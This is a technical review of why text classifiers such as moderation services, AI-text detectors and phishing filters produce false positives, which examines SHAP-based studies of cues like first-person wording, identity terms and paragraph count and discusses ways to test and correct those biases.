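
In content moderation, a classifier can wrongly flag posts about personal experiences because it gives too little weight to first-person wording. A post that says "he called me" followed by a slur contains the same slur as an attack, so a classifier that ignores the words "called me" will flag it, even though those words indicate that the writer is the target.

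*Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media* (2024) reports, citing earlier research, that systems relying on commercial toxicity scores struggle to distinguish people who commit racial microaggressions (everyday slights and insults) from people who recall experiencing them. As a result, these systems often penalise the users they are supposed to protect. Its discussion of this problem doesn't pool explanations or count a classifier's errors.

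*Beyond Binary Classification* (2026) labels reports of sexism in social media videos as non-sexist, whether the speaker describes their own experience or someone else's. Under that rule, flagging a woman's account of a partner who isolated her is a false positive. The rule doesn't establish how often classifiers make this mistake, and not all errors involve personal accounts. Bazaid and Zubiaga read GPT-5.6 Terra's errors and found that it also flagged neutral debate about gender roles. It still did so, though less often, when they gave it the annotators' definition of sexism.

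The most detailed evidence about personal health stories comes from Hussain, Zhao and Vincent (2025), in *An Audit and Analysis of LLM-Assisted Health Misinformation Jailbreaks Against LLMs*. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model from Google, look for health misinformation in 2,476 Reddit posts. It flagged 160, and a manual review found that 20 of those flags were wrong:

| | Flagged | Wrongly flagged | Wrongly flagged personal accounts |
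|---|---|---|---|
| Posts from health forums | 88 | 9 | 4 |
| Posts found by keyword | 72 | 11 | 2 |

The four accounts from health forums were about medicines. They described, for example, side effects of methotrexate or relief after taking Ativan, and made no medical claims. The other two were about getting the mpox vaccine. According to the model's explanations, such posts were unverifiable or made broad generalisations. Hussain and colleagues conclude that the model mistook individual experiences for claims about everyone.

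That is a reasonable reading of six posts, but the audit doesn't show that the model flags personal accounts more often than other harmless posts, because the researchers didn't count the personal accounts it passed. They also didn't compute attribution scores, and a model's stated reasons may not reflect what influenced it. The model might have flagged "Ativan helped me" because of "me", because of the drug's name, or because it overlooked "me" and read the sentence as general advice. Rewriting the post could separate these possibilities.

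Pooled scores would differ between the two cases. If first-person wording triggers the flag, it should have positive scores in many false positives. If the classifier ignores it, the drug names or slurs should have high scores and the pronouns scores near zero. Reducing the influence of pronouns might help in the first case but can't in the second, where pronouns need more influence.

Exempting every personal story would let some misinformation through, since Gemini also correctly flagged anecdotes that contained false generalisations or bad medical advice. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026), a study of cancer misinformation on Reddit, notes that such posts often mix personal experience with questions and partial truths. But when a platform removes accurate accounts, it makes it harder for patients to compare side effects and for people who have been abused to warn others.

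### When impersonal writing looks machine-made

Personal wording usually makes detectors of AI-written text less likely to produce false positives. In *Are we still able to recognize pearls?*, Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026) built a detector for machine-written peer reviews. Their data included 5,772 human reviews from 2016 and 2017 and 2,000 reviews by language models. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored every review from 0 to 1 on eight markers, and a classifier used these scores to predict whether a human or a language model had written it.

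One marker was "absence of personal signals", such as "I think", expressions of uncertainty and self-correction. A simpler version for editors without access to a language model uses this formula:

absence = max(0, 1 − s/3)

Here s is the number of phrases in the review that match a list of 14 personal expressions. A review with no matches scores 1, and one with three or more scores 0. A careful reviewer who writes "the proof is incomplete" instead of "I think the proof is incomplete" therefore looks more like a machine on this marker.

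The absence of personal signals had the largest mean absolute SHAP value in all three tree-based classifiers the researchers tested. In XGBoost, the value was 2.65, compared with 1.78 for the next marker, uniform language. Plots of the individual scores showed that a greater absence of personal signals pushed reviews toward the AI label.

Văduva and colleagues pooled these SHAP values over the whole dataset. On the test set, the tree-based classifiers wrongly flagged only three or four of 1,732 human reviews, far too few to reveal a pattern. The large SHAP value is a reason to worry that the detector might wrongly flag reviewers who write impersonally, but it isn't evidence that this happened often.

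The average scores also show that the classifiers must have learned something more complicated than "impersonal means AI":

| Reviews | Average absence of personal signals |
|---|---|
| Human | 0.41 |
| AI, ordinary instructions | 0.89 |
| AI, told to sound human (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 0.05 |
| AI, told to sound human (GPT 5.4) | 0.04 |

The researchers had told the last two groups to use phrases like "I think" and "after reading this twice", and their reviews sounded more personal than the human ones. The tree-based classifiers still caught about 99% of all the AI reviews, so they must have combined personal wording with other markers. Logistic regression, which gives each marker a fixed weight, wrongly flagged 211 human reviews, or 12%. It relied less on personal wording than XGBoost did, so personal wording alone can't explain those errors.

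Almost all of the human reviews came from one machine learning conference, and the detector may do worse in fields where reviewers avoid the first person. Testing this would require impersonal human reviews from those fields, with enough false positives to compare with the reviews the detector did not flag.

Two earlier studies provide similar evidence. *The Moral Turing Test* (2024) pooled SHAP values for a classifier that separated human from AI answers to moral questions, again without isolating the errors. The word "appropriate" was a strong sign of AI, and the researchers suggest that both the classifier and human judges associated formal reasoning with machines. *ChatGPT as a commenter to the news* (2023) used SHAP to examine only two selected errors. The classifier had attributed an impersonal, factual human comment to GPT-3.5 and a sentimental comment by GPT-3.5 to a human.

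People whose work or training discourages personal remarks are the most exposed to this kind of error. An editor who trusts the detector might discard a sound review because the reviewer kept to the evidence. Adding "I think" to every criticism might protect the reviewer, but it wouldn't improve the review, and anyone using a language model can ask it to add the same phrase.

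## Identity terms, tone, format and length as causes of errors

Researchers who study personal wording have mostly pooled scores over all of a classifier's predictions, so their results don't show how often it causes errors. The evidence is more direct for words that name social groups, because *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) pooled scores over the errors. It used more than five million queries to audit five commercial services that websites use to moderate posts: Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service, and Perspective API from the Google unit Jigsaw. The texts came from four datasets, each balanced between hateful and harmless texts: Civil Comments (reader comments), HateXplain (posts), SBIC (implied stereotypes), and ToxiGen (partly written by language models).

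### Words that name social groups

An outside auditor sees only a service's scores, so Hartmann and colleagues used a form of SHAP that requires only those scores. They explained only the false positives and false negatives from ToxiGen and HateXplain, but this still took more than a million queries, including two weeks of continuous requests to Microsoft's service and Perspective.

The researchers pooled the scores separately for each service, dataset and type of error. They used a clustering algorithm to group similar tokens, such as "woman", "women" and "female", then averaged the scores within each group and ranked the groups. In OpenAI's false positives on ToxiGen, the top five were "gay", "kill", "chinese", "muslim" and "christians". For Google's service, 26 of the top 50 were identity words.

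Averaging in this way resembles the mean when present, which can favour rare tokens, and the top-five lists include fragments such as "uts" and "ded". The researchers also didn't explain any correct decisions, so there is no comparison group. The word "gay" might have just as strong an effect in the hateful posts that OpenAI's service rightly flags, or in the harmless ones it passes.

Two of the researchers also read 928 false positives, about 5% of those from the two datasets, and sorted them by the apparent reason for the mistake. The table shows the three most common reasons overall, next to each service's false positive rates.

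| | False positive rate, ToxiGen | False positive rate, HateXplain | Neutral mention of a group | Description of a hateful or political topic | Slur used without hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.2% | 44.2% | 20% | 16% | 16% |
| Google | 39.1% | 76.8% | 18% | 35% | 5% |
| Microsoft | 16.4% | 61.2% | 27% | 9% | 16% |
| OpenAI | 5.6% | 41.1% | 15% | 12% | 13% |
| Perspective | 1.2% | 42.3% | 6% | 16% | 23% |

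Neutral mentions account for at most about a quarter of any service's false positives. Together with the descriptions, many of which also name a group, they account for between 22% (Perspective) and 53% (Google). The readers judged only 2–13% of the posts to be hateful after all, so most of these false positives seem to be real errors. Eilertsen and colleagues found a much higher share of problematic labels, 56%, when they reviewed a classifier's disagreements with HateXplain.

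The readers consulted the SHAP scores while sorting, so the categories are not independent evidence for the pooled scores. For example, if SHAP highlighted only the name of a group in an otherwise neutral sentence, the readers recorded a neutral mention. A flaw in the SHAP scores could therefore have affected both the categories and the pooled scores.

In another experiment, Hartmann and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing words for marginalised groups with words for dominant ones, such as "gay" with "straight", in about 35,000 sentence pairs and comparing the services' scores. Sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Words for LGBTQ people raised the scores of all five services. This matches the pooled scores, in which every service had "gay" or "homosexuality" among its top five tokens in false positives on at least one dataset.

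Swapping one identity term for another measures only the difference between the two, so it misses any bias they share. On average across the services, "Being white is fun" scored 0.33 and "Being black is fun" scored 0.31, while "Being male is fun" scored 0.18. The small gap between "black" and "white" is therefore weak evidence that the services treat "black" as a neutral word.

The experiments seem to conflict on one point. Google's service had a very high false positive rate on texts about Muslims, yet replacing "muslim" with "christian" made little difference to its scores. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that other words, such as "Islam", caused the errors, but "islam" was one of the words they replaced.

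The choice of categories may be a better explanation. Google's service scores text in 16 categories. Some describe abuse, such as "Insult" and "Derogatory", and others describe topics, such as "Religion & belief", "Health" and "Finance". For each dataset, the researchers chose the categories that fitted best and used the highest score among them. Their list of hate speech categories includes the topics. If the topics counted, a harmless sentence about Judaism would have registered as hate speech because the service correctly recognised its subject.

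This would fit several of the results. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, half of which were harmless, and the top tokens in its false positives included "mormon", "hindu", "weapon" and "tax". This would also explain the small difference between "muslim" and "christian", because both words are about religion. The count of 26 identity words may therefore partly reflect the audit's settings. The result for "gay" is more reliable because it appeared across services with different categories.

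A finding about one service may not apply to another. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025) compared seven moderation systems on more than 1.3 million synthetic sentences about 125 groups and found that the systems gave identical content markedly different scores, especially for some groups. The services also change. Hartmann and colleagues ran their experiments between March and August 2024, and Perspective will shut down on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

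Newer systems still make errors on slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four general language models and four moderation systems on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. Community members had labelled each post as reclaimed or derogatory. No system's decisions reliably matched these labels, and all eight systems did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' justifications more than their decisions.

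Some of this disagreement may come from missing information rather than overreaction to a word. The annotators assumed that each post's writer belonged to the group, which a moderation system usually can't know. A pooled score for the slur would be high in either case, so it couldn't distinguish a model that ignores the context from one that lacks the necessary information.

### Emotional and judgmental words

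Insults also rank highly in Hartmann and colleagues' lists. "Dumb" came first in the false positives of both Amazon's and Microsoft's services on ToxiGen, and "loser" and "coward" were in Perspective's top five on HateXplain. Calling a politician a loser is rude, but it isn't hate speech. Several of the services score insults and profanity separately, so part of the problem may be that people use a rudeness detector to detect hate speech.

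In news, a classifier may confuse emotional language with biased reporting. Ghosh concluded this about one detector of biased sentences, bias-detector, but not about a second, DA-RoBERTa-BABE-FT (DA-RoBERTa below). Bias-detector had 37 false positives and DA-RoBERTa had 12. Ghosh gives their false positive rates as 15.6% and 5.7%, but the actual rates, which can be calculated from the reported accuracy, precision and recall, are well below these.

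Suppose that b of every 1,000 sentences are biased. With precision P and recall R, a detector makes Rb(1/P − 1) false positives and (1 − R)b false negatives, so

Rb(1/P − 1) + (1 − R)b = 1,000 × (1 − accuracy)

Both detectors' figures give b = 559, which leaves 441 unbiased sentences. The outcomes per 1,000 sentences are:

| | bias-detector | DA-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 448 | 394 |
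| False positives | 37 | 12 |
| True negatives | 404 | 429 |
| False negatives | 111 | 165 |
| False positive rate | 8.4% | 2.7% |

The numbers of false positives match the numbers that Ghosh explained, so the test set probably had 1,000 sentences and the analysis probably covered every false positive.

Ghosh supports the difference in false positive rates with McNemar's test, which compares how many sentences each classifier alone gets wrong. The result was significant (p = 0.017), but the test also counted false negatives. Bias-detector made 148 errors in total and DA-RoBERTa made 177, so the result favours bias-detector. Applied to false positives alone, the test would favour DA-RoBERTa with a p-value below 0.001, however much the two classifiers' false positives overlap. DA-RoBERTa therefore produces fewer false positives, though this may be partly because it flags fewer sentences overall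 (406 compared with 485).

Ghosh also found that bias-detector's scores were larger in false positives, with a mean absolute value of 0.0354, than in true positives. Ghosh interpreted this as reliance on strong but misleading cues. But absolute values also include evidence against a flag. Three of the four highest-ranked words in these false positives were "said" (−0.13), "tuesday" (−0.11) and "could" (−0.11), all of which pushed bias-detector toward the correct decision. Sentence length can also affect the mean, because the same total spread over fewer words gives a higher average.

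Ghosh thinks these negative scores suggest that word-level SHAP missed interactions between words. But SHAP scores include interactions, and together with the base value they must add up to the output, which averaged 0.80 in these errors. Either the base value was already high, or many smaller positive scores outweighed the negative ones. A list of the words with the largest absolute scores could easily leave out those smaller scores.

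The evidence that emotional tone causes errors is that emotional and judgmental words made up a similar share of bias-detector's top 100 words in false positives and true positives. A detector that overreacts to such words would produce this pattern, but so would one that weights them sensibly and occasionally makes mistakes. The intensifiers "highly" and "very" each scored about +0.06 in the false positives. This supports Ghosh's view, but the effect is small.

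A better test would compare how often bias-detector flags unbiased sentences with and without emotional words. Ghosh explained 100 true negatives, so a first comparison would need no new explanations.

DA-RoBERTa's errors had more function words and words about time, and weaker emotional words. Its highest-scoring word was "claims", at +0.21, but forms of "claim" also helped it flag biased sentences correctly. With only 12 errors, a single sentence can determine a word's average, so these results are better treated as ideas to test on new articles.

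### Paragraphs, compression and length

A classifier can also use properties of the whole text. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) started with 38 measurements, including sentence length, vocabulary and punctuation, and built AI-text detectors from the 30 most useful. They kept the share of pronouns but dropped the share of first-person pronouns, so their detectors had no direct measure of personal wording, unlike the peer-review detector of Văduva and colleagues.

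They analysed the errors of a random forest trained on COLING, a large collection of human and AI texts from many sources. On 10,000 test texts, it had 6,141 true positives, 2,753 false positives, 967 true negatives and 139 false negatives. Its F1 score was

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN) = 12,282 / 15,174 = 0.81

The detector wrongly flagged 2,753 of 3,720 human texts, a false positive rate of 74%. Its F1 score still looks respectable because F1 ignores true negatives and AI texts made up most of the test set. A program that flagged every text would have had an F1 score of 0.77.

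For the two most important features and for length, Pudasaini and colleagues report these averages:

| | Paragraphs, mean | Paragraphs, median | Compression ratio, mean | Compression ratio, median | Words, mean | Words, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 4.1 | 1 | 0.574 | 0.548 | 221 | 171 |
| True negatives | 24.7 | 17 | 0.628 | 0.518 | 421 | 212 |
| True positives | 5.4 | 1 | 0.535 | 0.510 | 243 | 198 |
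| False negatives | 13.2 | 3 | 0.724 | 0.557 | 177 | 183 |

Paragraph count shows the clearest pattern. The typical human text the detector flagged had one paragraph, like the typical AI text, while the typical human text it passed had 17. Paragraph count is a shortcut because it can change without a change of author. The detector counts paragraphs by line breaks, so copying an essay into a form that removes them could make it look more like AI.

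SHAP scores for paragraph count averaged 0.109 higher in false positives than in false negatives, the largest difference for any feature. This is weak evidence of a bias, because the selection effect could produce such a difference even if the detector were right to rely on paragraph count.

The reported averages can also be used to compare texts grouped by number of paragraphs, which avoids this problem. At least 484 of the 967 true negatives had 17 or more paragraphs. The false positives averaged 4.13 paragraphs, and each had at least one, so at most 539 of them could have had 17 or more. The detector therefore flagged at most 53% of the human texts with 17 or more paragraphs and at least 82% of those with fewer. Texts with many paragraphs may differ in genre or length too, so this gap doesn't prove that line breaks caused the errors.

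The evidence about compression is much weaker. The compression ratio is the size of a text after compression divided by its original size, so repetitive texts have low ratios. Pudasaini and colleagues use the mean ratios to argue that the detector associates repetition with AI. But the medians for true positives and true negatives are almost the same (0.510 and 0.518), and the median for false positives is higher than both. The typical human text that the detector flagged as AI was therefore less repetitive than the typical one it classified correctly.

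A few very short texts could account for the conflict between the means and the medians. A compressed file contains fixed overhead, and a text of a dozen words has little repetition to remove, so its compression ratio can be above 1. The most common length among the false negatives was 14 words, and a few texts this short could have raised the false negatives' mean ratio to 0.724.

Length shows a similar but smaller problem. The mean length of false positives was 47% below that of true negatives, but the median was only 19% lower. Pudasaini and colleagues recommend a minimum length, which makes sense for texts of 14 or 34 words, where most of the measurements are unreliable. However, more than half of the false positives had at least 171 words, so a 100-word minimum would not prevent most of them.

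The researchers also argue that detectors learn the quirks of their training data. The performance results are good evidence for this, since a detector trained on another dataset, PAN CLEF, had an F1 score of 0.97 on that dataset but 0.67 on COLING. They add that the most important features differed between the datasets, with the diversity of parts of speech ranking first on PAN CLEF.

The second argument relies on part-of-speech diversity, which the researchers measure as entropy. They report averages of about 2.3 on PAN CLEF and 12.0 on COLING. An entropy of 12 bits would require about 4,000 different part-of-speech tags, but English taggers use only a few dozen, so the two averages can't come from the same calculation. The different rankings may partly reflect how the researchers computed the features.

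### Specific details and professional style

Some researchers have explained individual errors without pooling them. In *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox*, Morloher, Reschke and Mady (2026) had the language models Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma write local news stories from HuffPost headlines. They shortened the stories and the original articles to about 150 words and tested three AI-text detectors on them. A RoBERTa detector trained on varied texts flagged only one of 1,199 human articles as AI-written but missed 1,877 of 3,597 AI stories. It flagged 339 of 2,000 human-written Wikipedia introductions.

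Morloher and colleagues pooled SHAP scores for 50 AI stories, all of which this detector had correctly flagged. The words "If", "interested" and "questions" had some of the highest scores, apparently because the stories often ended with offers such as "If you are interested, please reach out". The researchers attribute this to language models' tendency to be helpful. The prompt may also have encouraged such offers, since the researchers asked for stories for a neighbourhood app, while the human articles came from a national news site.

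Morloher and colleagues examined false negatives one at a time. In an AI-generated story about an invented trial, names such as "Thomas Biggs" and "Mesa County Courthouse" pushed the detectors toward the label "human". They call this specificity bias: the detectors treat concrete details as a sign of human writing even when a language model made them up.

The researchers explain the Wikipedia errors in nearly the opposite way. In one wrongly flagged entry, the top words included "John", "original" and "an", and they infer that the detector associates formal, factual writing with AI. But "John" is a specific name, and here it pushed the prediction toward "AI". Wikipedia introductions are full of names and dates, so a strong specificity bias should have kept many of them from being flagged. Both explanations could be true if a name's effect depends on the surrounding text, but a few examples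 can't establish that.

"John", "original" and "an" also had exactly the same score, +0.0149. Morloher and colleagues used Partition SHAP. If this method reaches its limit on model runs, it can score a stretch of text as a unit and divide the credit equally among its tokens. Identical scores for unrelated words suggest that this happened, so "John" may have had little effect of its own.

The researchers suggest that Wikipedia entries look machine-made because the writing varies too little (low burstiness), but they didn't measure this. They recommend measuring it and pooling the SHAP scores over all 339 false positives. Another of their detectors, trained mostly on answers to questions, wrongly flagged 520 of the 1,199 human-written news articles. Pooling those errors would also be worthwhile, and the 679 articles it passed could serve as a comparison group.

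Formal writing may affect phishing detectors differently. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026) trained three language models to separate spam and phishing from legitimate email. The best, a version of Google's Gemma 2, had an F1 score of 0.91 on a mixture of old and recent emails. The researchers conclude that it treated a professional style as a sign of legitimacy, which would make it miss well-written phishing.

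The main example is a newsletter from SearchSecurity, a trade publication. The words "Security" and "Industry News" pushed the model toward "legitimate" and outweighed "FREE" and "SPONSOR". But a genuine publication's newsletter is spam if the recipient didn't sign up for it, and the text may not show whether they did. The example also doesn't show that a professional tone would hide a real phishing attempt.

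The labels create a wider problem. When Bobe and colleagues used the model to check them, its confident predictions contradicted 9,834 of the 54,743 labels. Some of these labels were clearly wrong, such as a "Nigerian prince" scam marked as legitimate, but this check can't separate the model's mistakes from the annotators'. The paper also states that the model classified the disputed emails as spam although they were labeled legitimate, yet 4,038 of them came from a dataset that it describes as containing only phishing. An analyst would have to resolve this contradiction before pooling the errors.

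Bobe and colleagues call their method "semi-manual" because an analyst identifies a cluster of failures and inspects SHAP plots for representative examples. They propose automating it by pooling scores over thousands of failures and ranking the features that contribute most often. Applying this to missed phishing emails, with correctly detected ones as the comparison group, would be a much stronger test of the professional-style explanation.

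### How the evidence compares

| Suspected cause | Errors explained | Pooled over errors? | Evidence apart from attribution scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity words | False positives and false negatives of five services | Yes | Swapping the group changes the score |
| Emotional tone | 37 and 12 false positives | Yes | None |
| Paragraph count | False positives and false negatives of one detector | Yes | Human texts with fewer than 17 paragraphs are flagged more often |
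| Compression and length | The same errors as for paragraph count | Yes | Means and medians disagree on compression; the length gap is small by the medians |
| Specific details | Individual AI stories that detectors missed | No | None |
| Formal style, AI detection | Individual Wikipedia entries | No | The false positive rate is 17% on Wikipedia and 0.08% on news |
| Professional style, phishing | Individual missed emails | No | None |

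The evidence is strongest for identity words, particularly "gay", because the swaps directly changed the services' scores. The size of the problem is less certain, since neutral mentions of a group made up a minority of the false positives that Hartmann and colleagues read. Paragraph count has the next strongest evidence, which comes from thousands of errors and includes a difference in false positive rates, but nobody in these studies changed the line breaks and reran the detector.

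Emotional tone is a plausible cause of bias-detector's false positives, but the analysis needs more false positives and a count of the emotional sentences that the detector does not flag. The explanations based on specific details and professional style are even weaker, because a researcher who looks for a striking example among hundreds of errors will usually find one. The high false positive rate on Wikipedia shows that something about those texts misleads the detector. Formality may be the cause, but the Wikipedia entries also differ from the news articles in subject and structure.

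## Testing and correcting a suspected bias

An analyst should state the pooled pattern as a falsifiable claim before changing the suspected feature and rerunning the classifier. The claim has to specify the feature, the kind of text, which way the feature pushes the classifier's output, and the expected change in the error rate. For the example screener, the claim might be that first-person words push harmless posts toward a flag, and that rewriting those posts in the third person will at least halve their false positive rate. The analyst writes the claim down before looking at the half of the errors reserved for confirmation, then tests it on that half.

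The feature needs a definition that a program can apply. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose possible shortcuts as short expressions that are true or false of any text. They kept the expressions that were associated with a particular label in one part of the data and again in another, then tested whether classifiers relied on them. For a task about whether one sentence follows from another, ten expressions passed the statistical check. Editing the texts confirmed that BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, raised the odds of a label tenfold in the data, but neither model relied on it.

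### Matching texts and editing them

The easiest test compares error rates on real texts. For example, the screener's error rate was 20% on harmless posts with first-person words and 1.8% on those without. A fairer comparison would pair posts of similar length, topic and symptoms. This matching uses no artificial text, but it balances only the differences the analyst thought to measure.

In a counterfactual edit, the analyst changes a text and compares the classifier's output on the two versions. Removing the first-person wording tests whether a flag depends on it, and adding it to impersonal posts tests whether it is enough to cause one. The analyst should also edit texts that the classifier got right, because a false positive can only stay wrong or become right, so almost any rewrite will appear to correct a few. Hartmann and colleagues found that swapping identity words generally changed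 scores more in harmless sentences than in hateful ones, which is another reason to test both classes.

A control edit shows how much rewriting by itself affects a classifier's output. Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, corrected the grammar of essays by non-native English writers without changing their content, and the probability of AI authorship given by an AI-text detector rose by 0.15 to 0.21. Similar edits to newspaper articles that were already clean barely changed that probability, so the detector was reacting to the more standard English rather than to the editing itself.

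Language models make rewriting easy, but they also correct things they weren't asked to change. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, demonstrated the problem on a reward model, a program that scores the quality of a text. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite the reviews to begin with a consonant, and GPT-4o fixed the typos too. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which made it look as if the reward model gave lower scores to reviews that began with a vowel.

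Their solution is to rewrite twice. For personal wording, the estimate for one post would be

effect = f(post rewritten in the third person, then back in the first) − f(post rewritten in the third person)

The language model has rewritten both versions, so neither has the original typos. In the experiment, the second rewrite restored the initial vowel and the score stayed at −5.6, correctly indicating that the vowel had no effect. The method assumes that the language model makes the same kinds of side changes in both directions, and that these changes affect the score independently of the feature under study.

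Rewriting twice doesn't help if the edit changes the true label. *VoirDire* (2026), a study of language models that judge other models' answers, separates the measured change into four parts:

measured change = intended change + accidental change to what the label measures + other side effects + random noise

The checks on a rewrite should keep the two middle parts small compared with the first, but don't have to eliminate them. Ravuru and Srivastava used a second language model to reject bad edits, and in an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept their label. That error rate is low enough to detect a large effect, but not a change of a few percentage points.

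Rewriting a text in the third person can change whether it should be flagged. If the writer is a student with exams, "She can't sleep" is as harmless as "I can't sleep". But if the writer is at risk, the third-person version describes someone else, and a good classifier might be right not to flag it. Dropping the pronoun ("Can't sleep again") keeps the writer as the subject, but it works only in some sentences and makes the style more clipped.

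### Rewriting the screener's first-person posts

Suppose that the confirmation half bears out the claim about the screener. Over the full set of 1,000 posts, rewriting every first-person post in the third person gives these results, where recall is the share of at-risk posts that the screener flags:

| | Original posts | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| False positives (of 800 harmless posts) | 80 | 35 |
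| False positive rate | 10% | 4.4% |
| True positives (of 200 at-risk posts) | 160 | 130 |
| Recall | 80% | 65% |
| Share of flags that are right | 67% | 79% |

The margin of error is about 1.6 percentage points for the fall in the false positive rate and about 5 points for the fall in recall, so neither fall is due to chance.

All 45 cleared posts come from the 72 false positives that contained first-person words. This lowers the false positive rate on harmless first-person posts from 20% to 7.5%, a larger drop than the claim predicted. The rate on other harmless posts was 1.8%, so the wording itself accounts for 12.5 points of the original 18.2-point gap. The remaining 5.7 points come from whatever else people mention when they write about themselves, which couldn't have been separated from the effect of wording using the error rates alone.

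Only the first-person wording changed, so it caused those 45 errors. But 30 correct flags also depended on it, because the other words in those posts weren't enough to reach the threshold. First-person wording is also informative, since it is more common in at-risk posts than in harmless ones. The lost flags alone wouldn't prove this, because even a useless feature lifts some at-risk posts over the threshold if its weight is positive. A more direct check is to lower the threshold for the rewritten posts until the false positive rate is back at 10%. If recall is still below 80%, first-person wording was helping the screener tell the two kinds of post apart.

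Removing the cue completely would make the screener miss two more people for every three false alarms it prevented. Many operators would therefore prefer to reduce the weight of first-person words rather than set it to zero.

### Template tests and the identity-swap study

A template test replaces real posts with fixed sentences that have a slot, such as "I can't stand [group]". Only the word in the slot changes, and every version has the same agreed label, so any difference in the results must come from that word. But the sentences are short and artificial, so the test can't show how often the classifier makes the same mistake on real posts.

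Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, used 421 templates from a public test set called HateCheck. They filled each one with seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Of the templates, 325 were hateful and 96 were not. Four language models labelled all the sentences, and each had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on hateful and on harmless texts) of at least 95% on HateCheck as a whole. For each group, the researchers calculated

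excess error = average over templates of [error on this group − average error on the other six groups]

An error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0. If a model misses only the version about women, that template adds 1 to the sum for women. The table gives the results for women and immigrants in percentage points, with 95% intervals from resampling the templates:

| | Hateful, missed: women | Hateful, missed: immigrants | Harmless, flagged: women | Harmless, flagged: immigrants |
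|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | +8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) | +2.9 (1.0 to 5.1) | −0.3 (−0.9 to 0.0) | −0.3 (−0.9 to 0.0) |
| DeepSeek Flash | +4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) | +0.8 (−0.6 to 2.3) | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.0) | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.0) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | +1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) | −0.2 (−1.0 to 0.7) | −1.2 (−2.3 to −0.3) | 0.0 (−1.9 to 2.6) |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | +0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) | −0.2 (−0.4 to 0.0) | +1.4 (−0.5 to 4.2) | +2.6 (0.0 to 6.1) |

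For the other five groups, every interval for missed hateful statements included zero. Hy4 missed 32 hateful statements about women. Its excess of 8.3 points implies that it missed only about five for the average other group. Four models, seven groups and two kinds of error give 56 intervals, and about three of them would exclude zero by chance. Chance is not a plausible explanation for Hy4's and DeepSeek's results on women, but it could explain GLM's.

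The models' stated reasons may explain the difference. In 22 of 30 templates where Hy4 failed for women but not for every group, it described the statement about women as personal or not aimed at a group, but described the same words about another group as an attack on that group. Wang and Song conclude that the models apply a different standard to women.

Part of the gap may come from templates such as "I really am just going to murder that woman." People say "that woman" simply to point someone out, whereas "that trans person" draws attention to the group, so swapping one for the other arguably changes what the sentence is about. But this can't explain why Hy4 missed "Women are just so sickening."

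The study also shows why raw error rates can mislead. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% for any other group. When the groups were compared on identical templates, the excess fell to 3.6 percentage points (0.2 to 7.8). Eight of the 13 false positives involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. Wang and Song infer that most gaps in false positives come from the make-up of the test set. But with only 96 harmless templates, a single error changes a group's rate by about one point, so the test could easily miss a real gap of two or three points.

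### Tracing the pattern to the training data

An edit can show that a classifier relies on a word, but the reason usually lies in the training data. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, trained simple classifiers on Amazon reviews, 200,000 in each of five product categories. "Problems" was strong evidence of a positive review because satisfied customers wrote "no more problems" and "without any problems". "Fit" predicted negative reviews of car parts because buyers rarely mention the fit unless it is wrong.

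To investigate a puzzling word, the researchers counted the positive and negative training reviews that contained it, read examples of each, and extracted typical phrases. To find the phrases, a program added up to five words on either side of the word until another language model gave the phrase more than an 80% probability of being positive (or negative). It then selected phrases that were common and differed in meaning.

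The researchers tested these tools on 300 people. Without any tools, participants guessed the word's usual sentiment correctly half the time, no better than chance. The label counts made them more accurate, but they still struggled to think of situations where people would use the word that way. The counts worked best when combined with examples or phrases.

A surprising word isn't necessarily a bias, since "problems" was a useful clue on new reviews too. To test whether a depression screener's reliance on "I" is a bias, the analyst should count labels separately for each source of posts. If "I" predicts risk over the whole training set but hardly at all among posts from the same forum, the classifier has mostly learned to recognise where the posts came from. The analyst can then examine phrases to see whether the remaining signal comes from "I can't cope" or from any sentence about the writer.

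### Four kinds of correction

If the training data caused the bias, a developer can start by changing it, either by adding harmless first-person posts or by adjusting how often each combination of feature and label appears. Ravuru and Srivastava adjusted these frequencies for toxicity classifiers. For each suspected shortcut, they built equal-sized groups of toxic and harmless comments with and without it, and retrained only the classifier's last layer on them. They then measured accuracy on 16 groups of test comments, one toxic and one harmless for each of eight identities. On the worst group, BERT's accuracy rose from 59% to 72% and RoBERTa's from 56% to 72%, while BERT's overall accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. No annotator had to label the identities. The same method didn't help on the sentence-comparison task.

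Another option is to penalise the classifier during training for relying on the wrong words, such as the names of social groups. Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, rewarded a hate speech classifier for picking out the words that annotators had highlighted, and penalised it if its internal features revealed which group a post was about:

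L = L_task + 0.5 × L_adv + 0.2 × L_rat

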